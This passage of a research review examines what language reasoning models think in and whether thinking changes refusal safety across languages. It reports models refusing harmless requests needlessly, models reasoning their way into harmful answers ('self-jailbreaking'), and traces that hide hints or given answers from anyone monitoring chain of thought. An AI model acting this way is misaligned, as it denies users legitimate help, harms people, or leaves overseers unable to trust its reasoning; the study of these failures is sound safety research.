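The default can also depend on the language of the question. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *x1* that Qwen3 models think by default in Russian about maths problems written in Russian, and in Chinese about those written in Chinese. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On school maths, the two Qwen3 models they tested wrote at least 96% of their sentences in Russian when asked to, but no more than 4% in German, French, Spanish, Japanese or Swahili when asked to use those languages.

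The final answer may also be in the wrong language. When Ye and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models school maths problems in Swahili, the models answered in Swahili only 26%, 50% and 64% of the time, from smallest to largest. After the team trained them to think in a specified language, all three thought in Swahili in at least 99.6% of cases but answered in Swahili only 24%, 54% and 65% of the time. A safety study should therefore record the language of each request, trace and answer. Otherwise, researchers may count an English refusal as evidence about how the model behaves in Swahili.

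### How training creates the default

DeepSeek's smaller models learned to reason by imitation. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) reports that the versions with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters all trained on the same 800,000 reasoning traces. English and Chinese are the most common languages in DeepSeek's training data, which Qi and colleagues think is why the models return to them.

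Reinforcement learning can strengthen a preference for English even if nobody rewards English directly. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, the trainer scores the model's attempts at a problem against one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model attempts a Japanese problem eight times. It thinks in English six times and gets four right, and it thinks in Japanese twice and gets both wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.5. Both Japanese attempts score below that average, so they have a negative advantage, while the English attempts average 0.67. The model learns to think in English because English has worked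 better.

A language reward can reverse this. If thinking in Japanese earns an extra point, the two Japanese attempts score 1 each and the group average rises to 0.75. Both Japanese attempts are now above average, despite their wrong answers. But if all eight attempts are in English, none earns the extra point, so the language reward doesn't change any attempt's advantage and the model learns nothing from it.

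In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Yuu Jinnai (2026), a researcher at the Japanese company CyberAgent, tried to train 8-billion-parameter models to think in Japanese. Jinnai first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B briefly on Japanese traces, then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for correct format, Japanese thinking and correct answers. After 4,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese, and the count was the same after 15,000 steps. Those traces appeared only when the task called for Japanese output. The same procedure worked on Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra pre-training on Japanese text, and all its traces were in Japanese within a few hundred steps.

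A model can learn to think in Japanese from a small number of examples. This suggests that Jinnai's conclusion, that Japanese pre-training and the language reward are both necessary, does not hold as a general rule. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3 translate its own traces for 200 questions into 30 languages, then fine-tuned it on the results, with a marker naming the language at the start of each trace. The trained models thought in Japanese every time they were told to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 translated traces per language, which raised compliance to about 80% in Japanese and nearly 100% in Thai and Telugu. Extra pre-training may still be necessary when a reward is used to make a model think in Japanese.

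Some developers use language rewards to discourage a model from switching languages within a trace. Jinnai reports that Mistral used a language-consistency reward to train Magistral, and Microsoft used one to train MAI-Thinking-1. Such a reward doesn't have to favour any particular language.

Extra pre-training on maths can increase the advantage of thinking in English. Barua and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that had received additional maths pre-training in English and Chinese, after fine-tuning both on the same 20,000 English traces. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the extra pre-training raised average accuracy from 80.4% to 81.4% when the models thought in English about questions in nine other languages. But when they had to think in the language of the question, it lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 21.2% in French and from 76.2% to 39.8% in Chinese, even though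 the extra data included Chinese. Later reinforcement learning would favour English even more strongly in a model like this.

### What does it cost to enforce another language?

Developers can usually make a model think in a particular language by writing the first sentence of its trace in that language. When Qi and colleagues tried this on the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with AIME problems, compliance with the requested language rose from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. Accuracy also fell on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 40% to 33%, but rose slightly on school maths, from 70% to 72%. The loss of accuracy is therefore largest on hard problems, and Qi and colleagues found that it generally shrinks as models get larger.

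Much of the loss in accuracy comes from reasoning in the other language rather than understanding the question. Barua and colleagues separated the two by comparing three conditions: question and thinking both in English, question in another language with thinking in English, and both in the other language. The table shows the results on MATH-500 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on English traces.

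| Language of the question | Thinking in English | Thinking in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 70.6% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

The model's score fell by only 4 points when it read the question in Telugu but reasoned in English, and by another 60 when it also reasoned in Telugu. With Swahili, the score fell by 23 points when only the question was in Swahili, and by another 50 when the model also reasoned in Swahili.

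Larger models don't necessarily close the gap. On AIME, switching from English thinking to the language of the question cut the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy by 28.8% on average. When it did switch, it was no better in any of the nine languages than the 7-billion-parameter model working entirely in English.

Barua and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made on AIME, and native speakers checked the classifications. Failures to produce proper output, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of the errors when the model thought in English and 11.3% when it thought in other languages. In a safety study, forcing a model to think in a low-resource language may therefore lower its unsafe response rate simply by breaking its answers.

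Zhao and colleagues saw signs of such breakdowns in Yoruba. Forcing a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to think in Yoruba cut its accuracy on MMMLU from 26% to 8%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. But forcing models to think in Bengali raised accuracy from 51% to 62% for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 51% to 65% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

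Training a model on reasoning in the target language can reduce the accuracy lost when it thinks in that language. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 reasoning traces translated into Telugu. When thinking in Telugu, it scored 15% on AIME and 34% on a test of general reasoning, compared with 3% and 16% after fine-tuning on 20,000 English traces. In French, where the model already reasoned well, translated traces gave slightly worse results than the larger English set. Part of the weakness in Telugu therefore comes from a lack of training examples, which developers can supply.

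Jinnai's Japanese-thinking model, CAT-Thinking, did about as well as English-thinking models on most tests written in English but worse on maths and science questions in Japanese. Jinnai suspects this is because the training tasks were mostly in English, even though the reasoning traces were in Japanese. The comparison may also favour CAT-Thinking, because most tests limited the output to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model had learned to stay within this limit. In one example it wrote 1,646 characters, while Qwen3-8B wrote 11,963.

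Thinking in a language other than English can also help. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B could solve between 3% and 9% of school maths problems, depending on the language, when thinking in another language but not when thinking in English. They trained models to choose the more useful language for each question. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in 45 regions, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 78.2% to 81.6%. Some of that gain may come from training on questions about culture rather than from the choice of language.

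CAT-Thinking, by contrast, did slightly worse than Swallow on everyday moral judgements from Japan, with 86.7% correct against 88.3%. It also did worse on moral questions translated from English, so Jinnai suspects that training dominated by maths and code had weakened its judgement in general. Finding out whether the thinking language itself changes a model's choices needs experiments that vary only that language.

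### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for the language of the hidden computation with a technique called the logit lens. At each layer, the model represents its current position in the text as a list of numbers. After the last layer, it multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the list from an earlier layer:

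probabilities at layer *l* = softmax(*W* × *h*ₗ)

Here *h*ₗ is the list of numbers at layer *l*, *W* is the matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. If a model answers in Japanese but its middle layers favour English words, this suggests that the computation leans towards English.

Jinnai used the logit lens to compare Qwen3-8B, Swallow and CAT-Thinking at the first token of each trace, with 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks and 30 from AIME. On science questions in English, Qwen3-8B shifted towards English words at an earlier layer than the other two models. Swallow and CAT-Thinking followed similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted towards English and CAT-Thinking towards other languages.

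Jinnai takes this as a sign that Japanese thinking is more than a surface effect. Jinnai also checked by hand and found mostly Japanese words in CAT-Thinking's early layers, where the other two models had many Chinese ones. But the curves also fit a simpler explanation, in which Swallow's extra pre-training changed the earlier layers and CAT-Thinking's reinforcement learning mainly changed the final choice of language. The measurement can't distinguish these explanations, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters and Jinnai could only count English against non-English tokens. It also covers only one token per trace, and Jinnai treats the results as suggestive rather than as evidence of causation.

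A more basic limitation of the logit lens is that it translates every list of numbers into words, even if the list represents an idea that belongs to no language. Suppose a model is about to write the French word "eau" and the lens shows "water" at a middle layer. We can't tell from this whether the model is working in English and translating at the end, or using a representation shared across languages that lies closer to "water" than to "eau".

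To test whether a model reasons in the user's language or through a computation shared across languages, researchers can change its internal numbers and see how its behaviour changes. *When Less Language Is More* (2025), cited by Jinnai, reports that removing language-specific components from a model improved its reasoning across languages. If the model reasoned in the user's language, removing those components should have made its reasoning worse. The result favours a shared computation, but it doesn't show that the model can use that computation equally well in every language.

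An experiment suggests that reasoning models don't necessarily think in the language of their reasoning traces. Zhao and colleagues translated Swahili and Telugu traces into English and gave them to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model together with maths questions in other languages. The model usually did better with the translations than with the original traces, even though the reasoning was the same. This could be because its computation leans towards English, or because its computation is shared across languages but was trained on more English text. Either way, the language of a trace doesn't prove which language the model computes in.

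### Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They test this in two main ways, which measure different things.

The first is to plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that favours one of the options. If the hint changes the answer but the trace never mentions it, the trace counts as unfaithful. *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2026) used adversarial hints, and nearly all the traces failed to mention them, according to *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026). This is a serious problem for anyone who reads traces to find out what influenced a model, but it doesn't show that the trace had no effect on the answer. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, build an argument for the suggested option and then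 base its answer on that argument.

Jinnai used this kind of omission to create training examples for software tools, giving a model the correct answer in its instructions and asking it to respond using its own judgement. The traces read as if the model had worked the answer out, with no mention that the instructions contained it.

The second way is to alter the trace. If the answer changes to match, the model relies on its trace. Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of traces for school maths problems, with each trace in the same language as its question. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the altered number as its answer in 12% of the English cases, compared with 40% to 61% in the ten other languages.

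Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. Their figures support this well for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek models based on Qwen, but less well for others. The 7-billion-parameter version copied the wrong number 56% of the time in English and 46% in French. The 70-billion-parameter model, based on Meta's Llama, copied it 24% of the time in English and 7% in Chinese.

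The result also depends on how researchers alter the trace. The two Qwen3 models seemed to ignore their traces in one test, where they almost never copied the wrong number, but they lost between 72% and 89% of their accuracy when the researchers deleted the last third of the trace. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the test problems in training. That could explain why they ignored the wrong number, but not why they did so badly without the end of the trace.

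Resck and colleagues explain the difference between languages by what a model already knows. If it can recall an answer, it has little need for its reasoning. If it can't, it has to follow the reasoning wherever it leads. They tested this on 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, using four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that reasoned step by step on instruction. In one test, another model replaced a word in the reasoning with its opposite. The researchers then measured how far this lowered the probability of the original answer:

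reliance = log(probability before the change) − log(probability after it)

On questions that mainly require knowledge, the change made 4% of English answers and 35% of Yoruba answers noticeably less probable. On maths and logic questions, average reliance did not rise in languages with less training text. This fits the explanation, because a model has to work out a maths answer in any language.

The individual answers show the same pattern. On knowledge questions that a model answered properly in both English and Yoruba, the altered word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On maths and logic questions, the corresponding counts were 73 and 40.

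The evidence has some weak points. The models produced usable reasoning and answers for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and the usable Yoruba responses may not be typical. Most of the difference in training text comes from two languages, Swahili and Yoruba. When Resck and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 30 usable responses, the contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank to about a quarter of its size and was no longer statistically significant. Larger models with long thinking traces may behave differently.

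If the pattern holds for refusals, faulty reasoning could do more harm in Yoruba than in English, and good reasoning could do more to protect the user. But refusing a request is different from recalling a fact or solving an equation, and none of these experiments used harmful requests. Researchers still need to test directly how a trace leads to a safe or unsafe answer.

A sentence that looks like a safety check may have little to do with safety. On maths, science and programming problems, 84.8% of CAT-Thinking's traces began with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai thinks this was a by-product of training, which rewarded only traces of at least ten tokens, and that the question was an easy way to reach that length. A search for signs of caution would therefore flag most of these traces, even though the problems gave no reason for caution.

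## Does thinking before answering make refusals more reliable?

Most experiments on thinking and refusal use only English requests, so they can't show whether thinking has a larger effect in another language. In English, thinking makes some models refuse more often and others comply more often, and differences in their safety training seem to explain much of this variation.

### The case for thinking

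A model that answers immediately has to start refusing or complying in its first few words. If it thinks first, it can work out the real aim of a disguised request, recall the rules that apply and consider whether the user might have a legitimate purpose.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method based on this idea, which Melody Guan and colleagues developed for the company's o-series reasoning models. They started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not trained on any safety data. They added written safety rules to its instructions, gave it safety-related requests and collected reasoning traces that referred to the rules. They then deleted the rules from the instructions and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so it had to learn to recall the rules. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored the results and could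 see the rules. According to OpenAI, earlier methods such as constitutional AI used written principles only to label training examples, so the model had to infer the principles from the labels.

OpenAI found that o1, which it trained in this way, combined resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. The improvement could have come from thinking, from the new safety training or from any other difference between the models. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI credits reasoning with helping its models follow safety rules, and reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while refusing fewer harmless ones. But Astra also had new training against jailbreaks, and OpenAI did not compare it with a version that doesn't think, so the cause of this improvement is also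 unclear.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, provide more direct evidence by varying how long o1-preview and o1-mini think. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the models thought for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, with important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can benefit too, but that longer thinking makes a model easier to attack if the attacker can see its reasoning. Both teams studied deliberate attacks, so their results may not apply to plain harmful requests.

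### How thinking can lead to compliance

Thinking can also turn a refusal into a harmful answer. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 200 harmful questions to three versions of GPT-3, with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step". In the newest version, text-davinci-003, the phrase cut the share of replies that discouraged the harmful behaviour from 78% to 25%. The two older versions discouraged it only 19% of the time without the phrase, and their rates fell by 1 and 4 points with it. The paper's average increase of 19.4 points in harmful replies therefore comes almost entirely from text-davinci-003, the only version that was fairly safe without the phrase.

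The phrase also reduced the rate of unbiased answers on three stereotyping tests by an average of 8.8 points. text-davinci-003 did better than its predecessors, improving slightly on average. An explicit instruction to treat social groups equally also helped it more than it helped them. With that instruction, step-by-step reasoning lowered text-davinci-003's score by about 1 point and the previous version's by about 12.

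The placement of the phrase may have contributed to the harmful replies. Shaikh and colleagues put it at the start of the model's reply, where a refusal would normally begin, and counted the reasoning that followed as part of the answer. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), putting the same phrase before the request had small and mixed effects on needless refusals across four model families, and the content of the models' safety training mattered more.

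Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models that had learned to reason from maths, science or programming problems. On a set of 313 harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while their reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. The reasoning models could still recognise harm, labelling 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked to classify them.

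Yong and Bach call one common pattern self-jailbreaking. A model identifies a request as harmful, then treats the user as a security professional, a student or a novelist, although nothing in the request suggests this, and complies. This reasoning accompanied 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it cannot explain all of them.

Part of the change happens before the reasoning trace begins. Yong and Bach measured a direction in the internal activations of s1.1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, that separates compliance from refusal. By the last token of a harmful request, the model's activations already pointed strongly towards compliance, while those of the original model pointed towards refusal. The trace also matters, because the researchers restored some refusals by strengthening the model's internal signal for harmfulness just after a self-jailbreaking sentence.

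Reasoning training can also make a model both more harmful and less willing to help. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the models they came from. Among the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, the average toxicity score under neutral instructions rose from 18% to 42%, and the refusal rate on short, harmless moral questions rose from 0.5% to 83%.

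These before-and-after comparisons combine the effects of thinking and extra training, as does any comparison of DeepSeek's R1 with its plain counterpart, V3. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, found higher unsafe response rates in thinking mode in nearly all comparisons across nine models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found almost no effect when they switched thinking on and off in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Across 200 harmful requests, the share that each model declined to fulfil changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, or three requests. This is a net change, so more than three requests may have switched, some from refusal to compliance and others from compliance to refusal.

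### The Princeton experiment

Ri and colleagues, at Princeton University, used requests that models are more likely to handle inconsistently. They used 2,500 harmful requests, 2,000 from a collection of jailbreak attempts and 500 from an expert-written test of risks to national security and public safety. They also used 2,885 harmless requests, most of which look harmful at first glance. The table shows how four open models responded with thinking on, and the direction in which thinking changed their responses.

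| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Odds ratio | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 86.9% | 6.0% | 2.4 | more compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (Ai2) | 70.6% | 21.2% | 1.5 | more compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (Microsoft) | 47.3% | 38.5% | 1.8 | more compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 26.5% | 44.9% | 3.4 | more refusal |

The odds ratio, calculated here from the two rates, is the odds of refusing a harmful request divided by the odds of refusing a harmless one. A model that refused both equally often would score 1. Models lower in the table refuse more requests of both kinds, but only GPT-OSS-20B is clearly better than the others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

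To measure the effect of thinking, Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each request with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether most answers in each group were refusals. The result was the same with and without thinking for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. When thinking changed the result, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to switch to complying with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to switch to refusing both. No model consistently improved on both sets.

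The verdict can stay the same even when the risk changes a lot. If a model refuses 30 times out of 32 without thinking and 18 times with thinking, the verdict is still "refusal", but the chance of a harmful answer has risen from 6% to 44%. Ri and colleagues therefore also counted smaller shifts and found largely the same pattern, though Phi was a mild exception. A remaining concern is that a model that has learned to always think may behave oddly when it has to answer immediately.

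The researchers also cut the models' reasoning short or forced it to continue past its natural stopping point. With more thinking, Qwen, Olmo and Phi usually complied more and GPT-OSS-20B usually refused more, but thinking beyond that point made little difference. A model may therefore be safer at one thinking setting than at another. OpenAI ran its August 2026 safety tests at the lowest settings, which account for most use.

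### When does a model settle on refusing?

Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal before the model had written any visible reasoning. They took the list of numbers in the model's final layer at the first token of the trace, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal:

P(refusal) = σ(*w* · *h*₀ + *b*)

Here *h*₀ is the list of numbers after standardisation and compression, *w* is a list of weights the probe learns, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. The researchers tested each probe on requests that were not in its training data.

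The probes' AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that the model went on to refuse than to one that it went on to answer. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, Ri and colleagues also had the probes predict, yes or no, whether the model would refuse. The average of their accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers was 76% to 88%.

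A probe that saw only the first word did no better than chance for most models, which means the signal was in the hidden numbers. The signal was weak while the model read most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt.

Predicting the answer well doesn't prove that the trace has no effect, because the trace might still lead the model to that answer. Ri and colleagues therefore sampled eight traces for each request, cut each one off at various points and generated eight final answers from each shortened trace. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that were refusals. This measure is 0 if all the answers agree, 0.19 if they split 95% to 5%, and 1 if they split evenly. Deciding each of the eight answers by coin flip would give an average of 0.875, but the models averaged less than 0.2 after only the first fifth of the trace.

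Ri and colleagues then had three other language models label each sentence in the reasoning traces from 500 requests as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched from leaning one way to leaning the other at least once. They generated 100 answers from the trace just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers. When a switch did have an effect, the answers nearly always moved in the same direction as the reasoning.

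*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that holding a model's reasoning trace constant sharply reduces the variation in whether it refuses, which suggests that whether it refuses can be determined during reasoning.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, a model always refuses or always answers each of 80, and its response to the other 20 depends on the trace it writes. A probe that predicted those 80 correctly and guessed on the rest would be right 90% of the time, even though a fifth of the outcomes depended on the trace. The probe also can't explain why two traces for the same request end differently. If both start with the same token, the hidden numbers at that token are identical, so the probe makes the same prediction for both. The outcome could still be settled after the first token but within the first fifth of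 the trace.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that some reasoning models maintain a strong internal signal for refusal through most of the reasoning trace, then lose it just before they answer. A model that seems to be heading towards a refusal may therefore still not refuse.

### Fewer harmful answers, more needless refusals

If thinking makes a model more cautious in general, it will prevent some harmful answers and block some useful ones. Most attempts to make thinking safer have the same effect. Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on their four models. Three insert safety reminders into the reasoning trace, and six retrain the model. None of the 36 combinations of defence and model reduced both harmful compliance and needless refusals.

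The simplest defence starts every trace with one short sentence about putting safety first. This cut Olmo's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised Olmo's refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. Phi did worse with the same sentence, refusing 71.9% of the harmless requests and only 68.1% of the harmful ones. The sentence made Phi more cautious without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

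Ri and colleagues conclude that defences mostly move models along the trade-off between harmful compliance and needless refusals, but some also help models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. One such method, RAPO, rewards a model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk of the request. It cut Olmo's harmful compliance to 17.7% and raised needless refusals to 49.9%. The odds ratio rose from 1.5 to 4.7, which means that Olmo became much better at making this distinction, as well as more cautious. Whether that is worth refusing half of these harmless requests depends on how often real users make them.

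*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a similar drawback for two safety-training methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. After training, the model was fully safe on plainly stated harmful requests. But the share of harmless requests it refused on XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and to 36.4% with the other. The model was also less reliable when it had to piece together a harmful goal from information scattered through a long text. Both results are consistent with the model having learned to react to alarming wording more than to work out what the user wants.

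OpenAI used XSTest to measure needless refusals and reported that o1 avoided this trade-off. Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B refused only 7.9% of requests on the same test, but 58.1% on the hard part of another test, OR-Bench. A model that scores well on XSTest can therefore still needlessly refuse requests that look more dangerous.

### Why safety training may decide the direction

A model's reasoning trace depends on what its training rewarded. Reinforcement learning on maths problems favours traces that find a way to complete the task and gives no reward for refusing, so a model trained this way is likely to use extra thinking to work out how to answer a harmful request. Deliberative alignment favours traces that check the request against safety rules, so a model trained this way is likely to consider whether it should answer at all. Thinking could therefore increase harmful compliance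 in the first model and reduce it in the second.

The Princeton results fit this explanation. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, and it was the only one of the four models that refused more when it thought. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B roughly matches the company's o4-mini in avoiding disallowed content. But GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the other three models in developer, design and training data, so the result from this one model can't show that deliberative alignment caused the increase in refusals.

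Yong and Bach provide better-controlled evidence. They added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1, and the model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests while keeping its reasoning ability. A small amount of safety data can therefore prevent most of the damage that reasoning training does to safety, at least in a 7-billion-parameter model answering in English. This result does not show whether the protection extends to other languages.

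More safety data doesn't always help, however. In the Princeton tests, training GPT-OSS-20B on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning more than doubled its harmful compliance. The same examples cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 41.0%. One possible reason is that they gave Qwen3-8B a habit of reasoning about safety that it lacked, but disrupted a better habit that GPT-OSS-20B already had.

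Researchers could test this explanation directly by training two copies of the same model to reason, one with safety examples and one without, and then testing each with thinking on and off. If safety training determines whether thinking makes refusals more or less reliable, thinking should reduce harmful compliance in the first copy and increase it in the second. Researchers would also need to include harmless requests to see whether the first copy had learned to recognise harm or only to refuse more often.

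## Does turning thinking on widen the safety gap between languages?

Two published comparisons tested models with and without reasoning in both English and another language, and they found opposite results. Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of xAI's Grok. The reasoning versions were much safer and had a smaller safety gap between English and Bengali. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. R1 was much less safe, and its gap between English and Chinese was about eleven times as large as V3's.

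| Models | Language | Unsafe without reasoning | Unsafe with reasoning | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | English | 35.4% | 10.0% | −25.4 | 0.20 |
| Grok | Bengali | 18.8% | 6.8% | −12.0 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | English | 12.9% | 62.2% | +49.3 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Chinese | 9.3% | 22.5% | +13.2 | 2.8 |

The DeepSeek rates are averages over four risk categories, and the last two columns are calculated here from the published rates.

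English changed more than the other language in both families. English was also the less safe language throughout, the reverse of the usual gap, so neither result directly shows what thinking does to a model that is safe in English but not in Bengali.

### Grok in English and Bengali

Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok was the only model family in their study with both. Both versions answered the same MultiJail requests, and each Grok rate in the table is based on about 25,200 responses.

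The gap between English and Bengali narrowed with reasoning on all three measures. English was worse by 16.6 percentage points without reasoning and by 3.2 points with it. The ratio between the two rates fell from 1.9 to 1.5, and the odds ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.5. None of the four rates is close enough to zero for a floor effect to hide a change.

Grok's gap narrowed because reasoning cut the odds of an unsafe answer by 80% in English but only 68% in Bengali. In a model that is less safe in Bengali, as is usual, the same reductions could leave Bengali users relatively worse off. For example, if a model gave unsafe answers to 10% of English requests and 20% of Bengali ones, the same reductions in odds would lower those rates to 2.2% and 7.3%. The gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 5, but the Bengali rate would go from twice the English rate to more than three times.

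The published Grok figures are slightly inconsistent. The reasoning and non-reasoning rates average 22.7% in English and 12.8% in Bengali, but the paper gives 22.0% and 12.3% for all 16 configurations. If the overall and non-reasoning rates are correct, the reasoning rates would be 8.6% and 5.8%, not the stated 10.0% and 6.8%. The gap with reasoning would then be 2.8 points instead of 3.2, which doesn't change the conclusion.

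Comparing only English and Bengali may exaggerate how much reasoning narrows the gap. English is Grok's least safe language and Bengali its safest when all 16 configurations are pooled. The non-reasoning versions produced most of the unsafe answers in that pool, so choosing the two extremes favours a pair that was far apart without reasoning. The other eight languages could show a smaller change.

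The judge may also have introduced error, since it agreed with human evaluators less in Bengali (an average kappa of 0.73) than in English (0.96), with 30 responses checked in each. If it missed a quarter of the harmful Bengali answers from both versions of Grok, the true Bengali rates would be 25.1% without reasoning and 9.1% with it. Reasoning would still have cut the Bengali rate by 64%, compared with 72% in English, but the two languages would be less than a point apart with reasoning. Missing the same share of harmful answers with and without reasoning changes the percentage-point gap between languages but not the relative effect of reasoning.

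Misunderstanding explains little here, because the audit for signs of it flagged only 330 of Grok's 50,400 Bengali responses. In the item-response model, the non-reasoning configurations also had the lowest general resistance to harmful requests, averaging −0.36 compared with 0.92 across all configurations. This is consistent with a broad weakness that was worst in English and that reasoning partly reduced in both languages.

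The comparison cannot establish whether thinking itself caused the improvement. The two versions of each model may have had different safety training, and the reasoning versions may have thought in English about Bengali requests. The large number of responses makes the rates precise, but they may not hold for other requests or models, because the test covers only 315 requests and two pairs of models from one company. On XSafety, the second set of requests, English was the least safe language in only half of the Grok configurations.

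### DeepSeek in English and Chinese

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model but trained them differently afterwards. Ying and colleagues tested both models in Chinese and English on 3,100 items based on a Chinese security standard for generative AI services. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The researchers left out results for a fifth category, the reliability of specialised services, because judging those answers takes expert knowledge.

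| Risk category | V3, English | V3, Chinese | V3 gap in points | R1, English | R1, Chinese | R1 gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement of rights | 9.4% | 6.1% | +3.3 | 66.1% | 19.7% | +46.4 |
| Business misconduct | 11.2% | 12.4% | −1.2 | 69.0% | 28.0% | +41.0 |
| Discrimination | 21.1% | 14.1% | +7.0 | 54.3% | 27.3% | +27.0 |
| Breaches of "core socialist values" | 9.9% | 4.5% | +5.4 | 59.5% | 14.8% | +44.7 |

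According to the paper's summary, the models were 21.7 points less safe in English than in Chinese. That figure averages a small gap for V3 (3.6 points) and a much larger one for R1 (almost 40 points). The summary also describes English as worse in every category, but V3 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers about business misconduct in English than in Chinese.

From V3 to R1, the unsafe rate rose much more in English than in Chinese, whichever scale is used. The rate multiplied by 4.8 in English and 2.4 in Chinese, and the odds multiplied by 11.1 and 2.8. The increase was also larger in English in each of the four categories. The category on "core socialist values" reflects Chinese political rules more than any widely shared idea of harm, but leaving it out changes little. The average increase is then 49 percentage points in English and 14 in Chinese.

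Ying and colleagues attribute R1's higher rates to its visible reasoning, but their design can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on the model, describes several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The training included a safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, that scored both the thinking trace and the answer. However, the last stage of reinforcement learning used rewards of this kind only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps.

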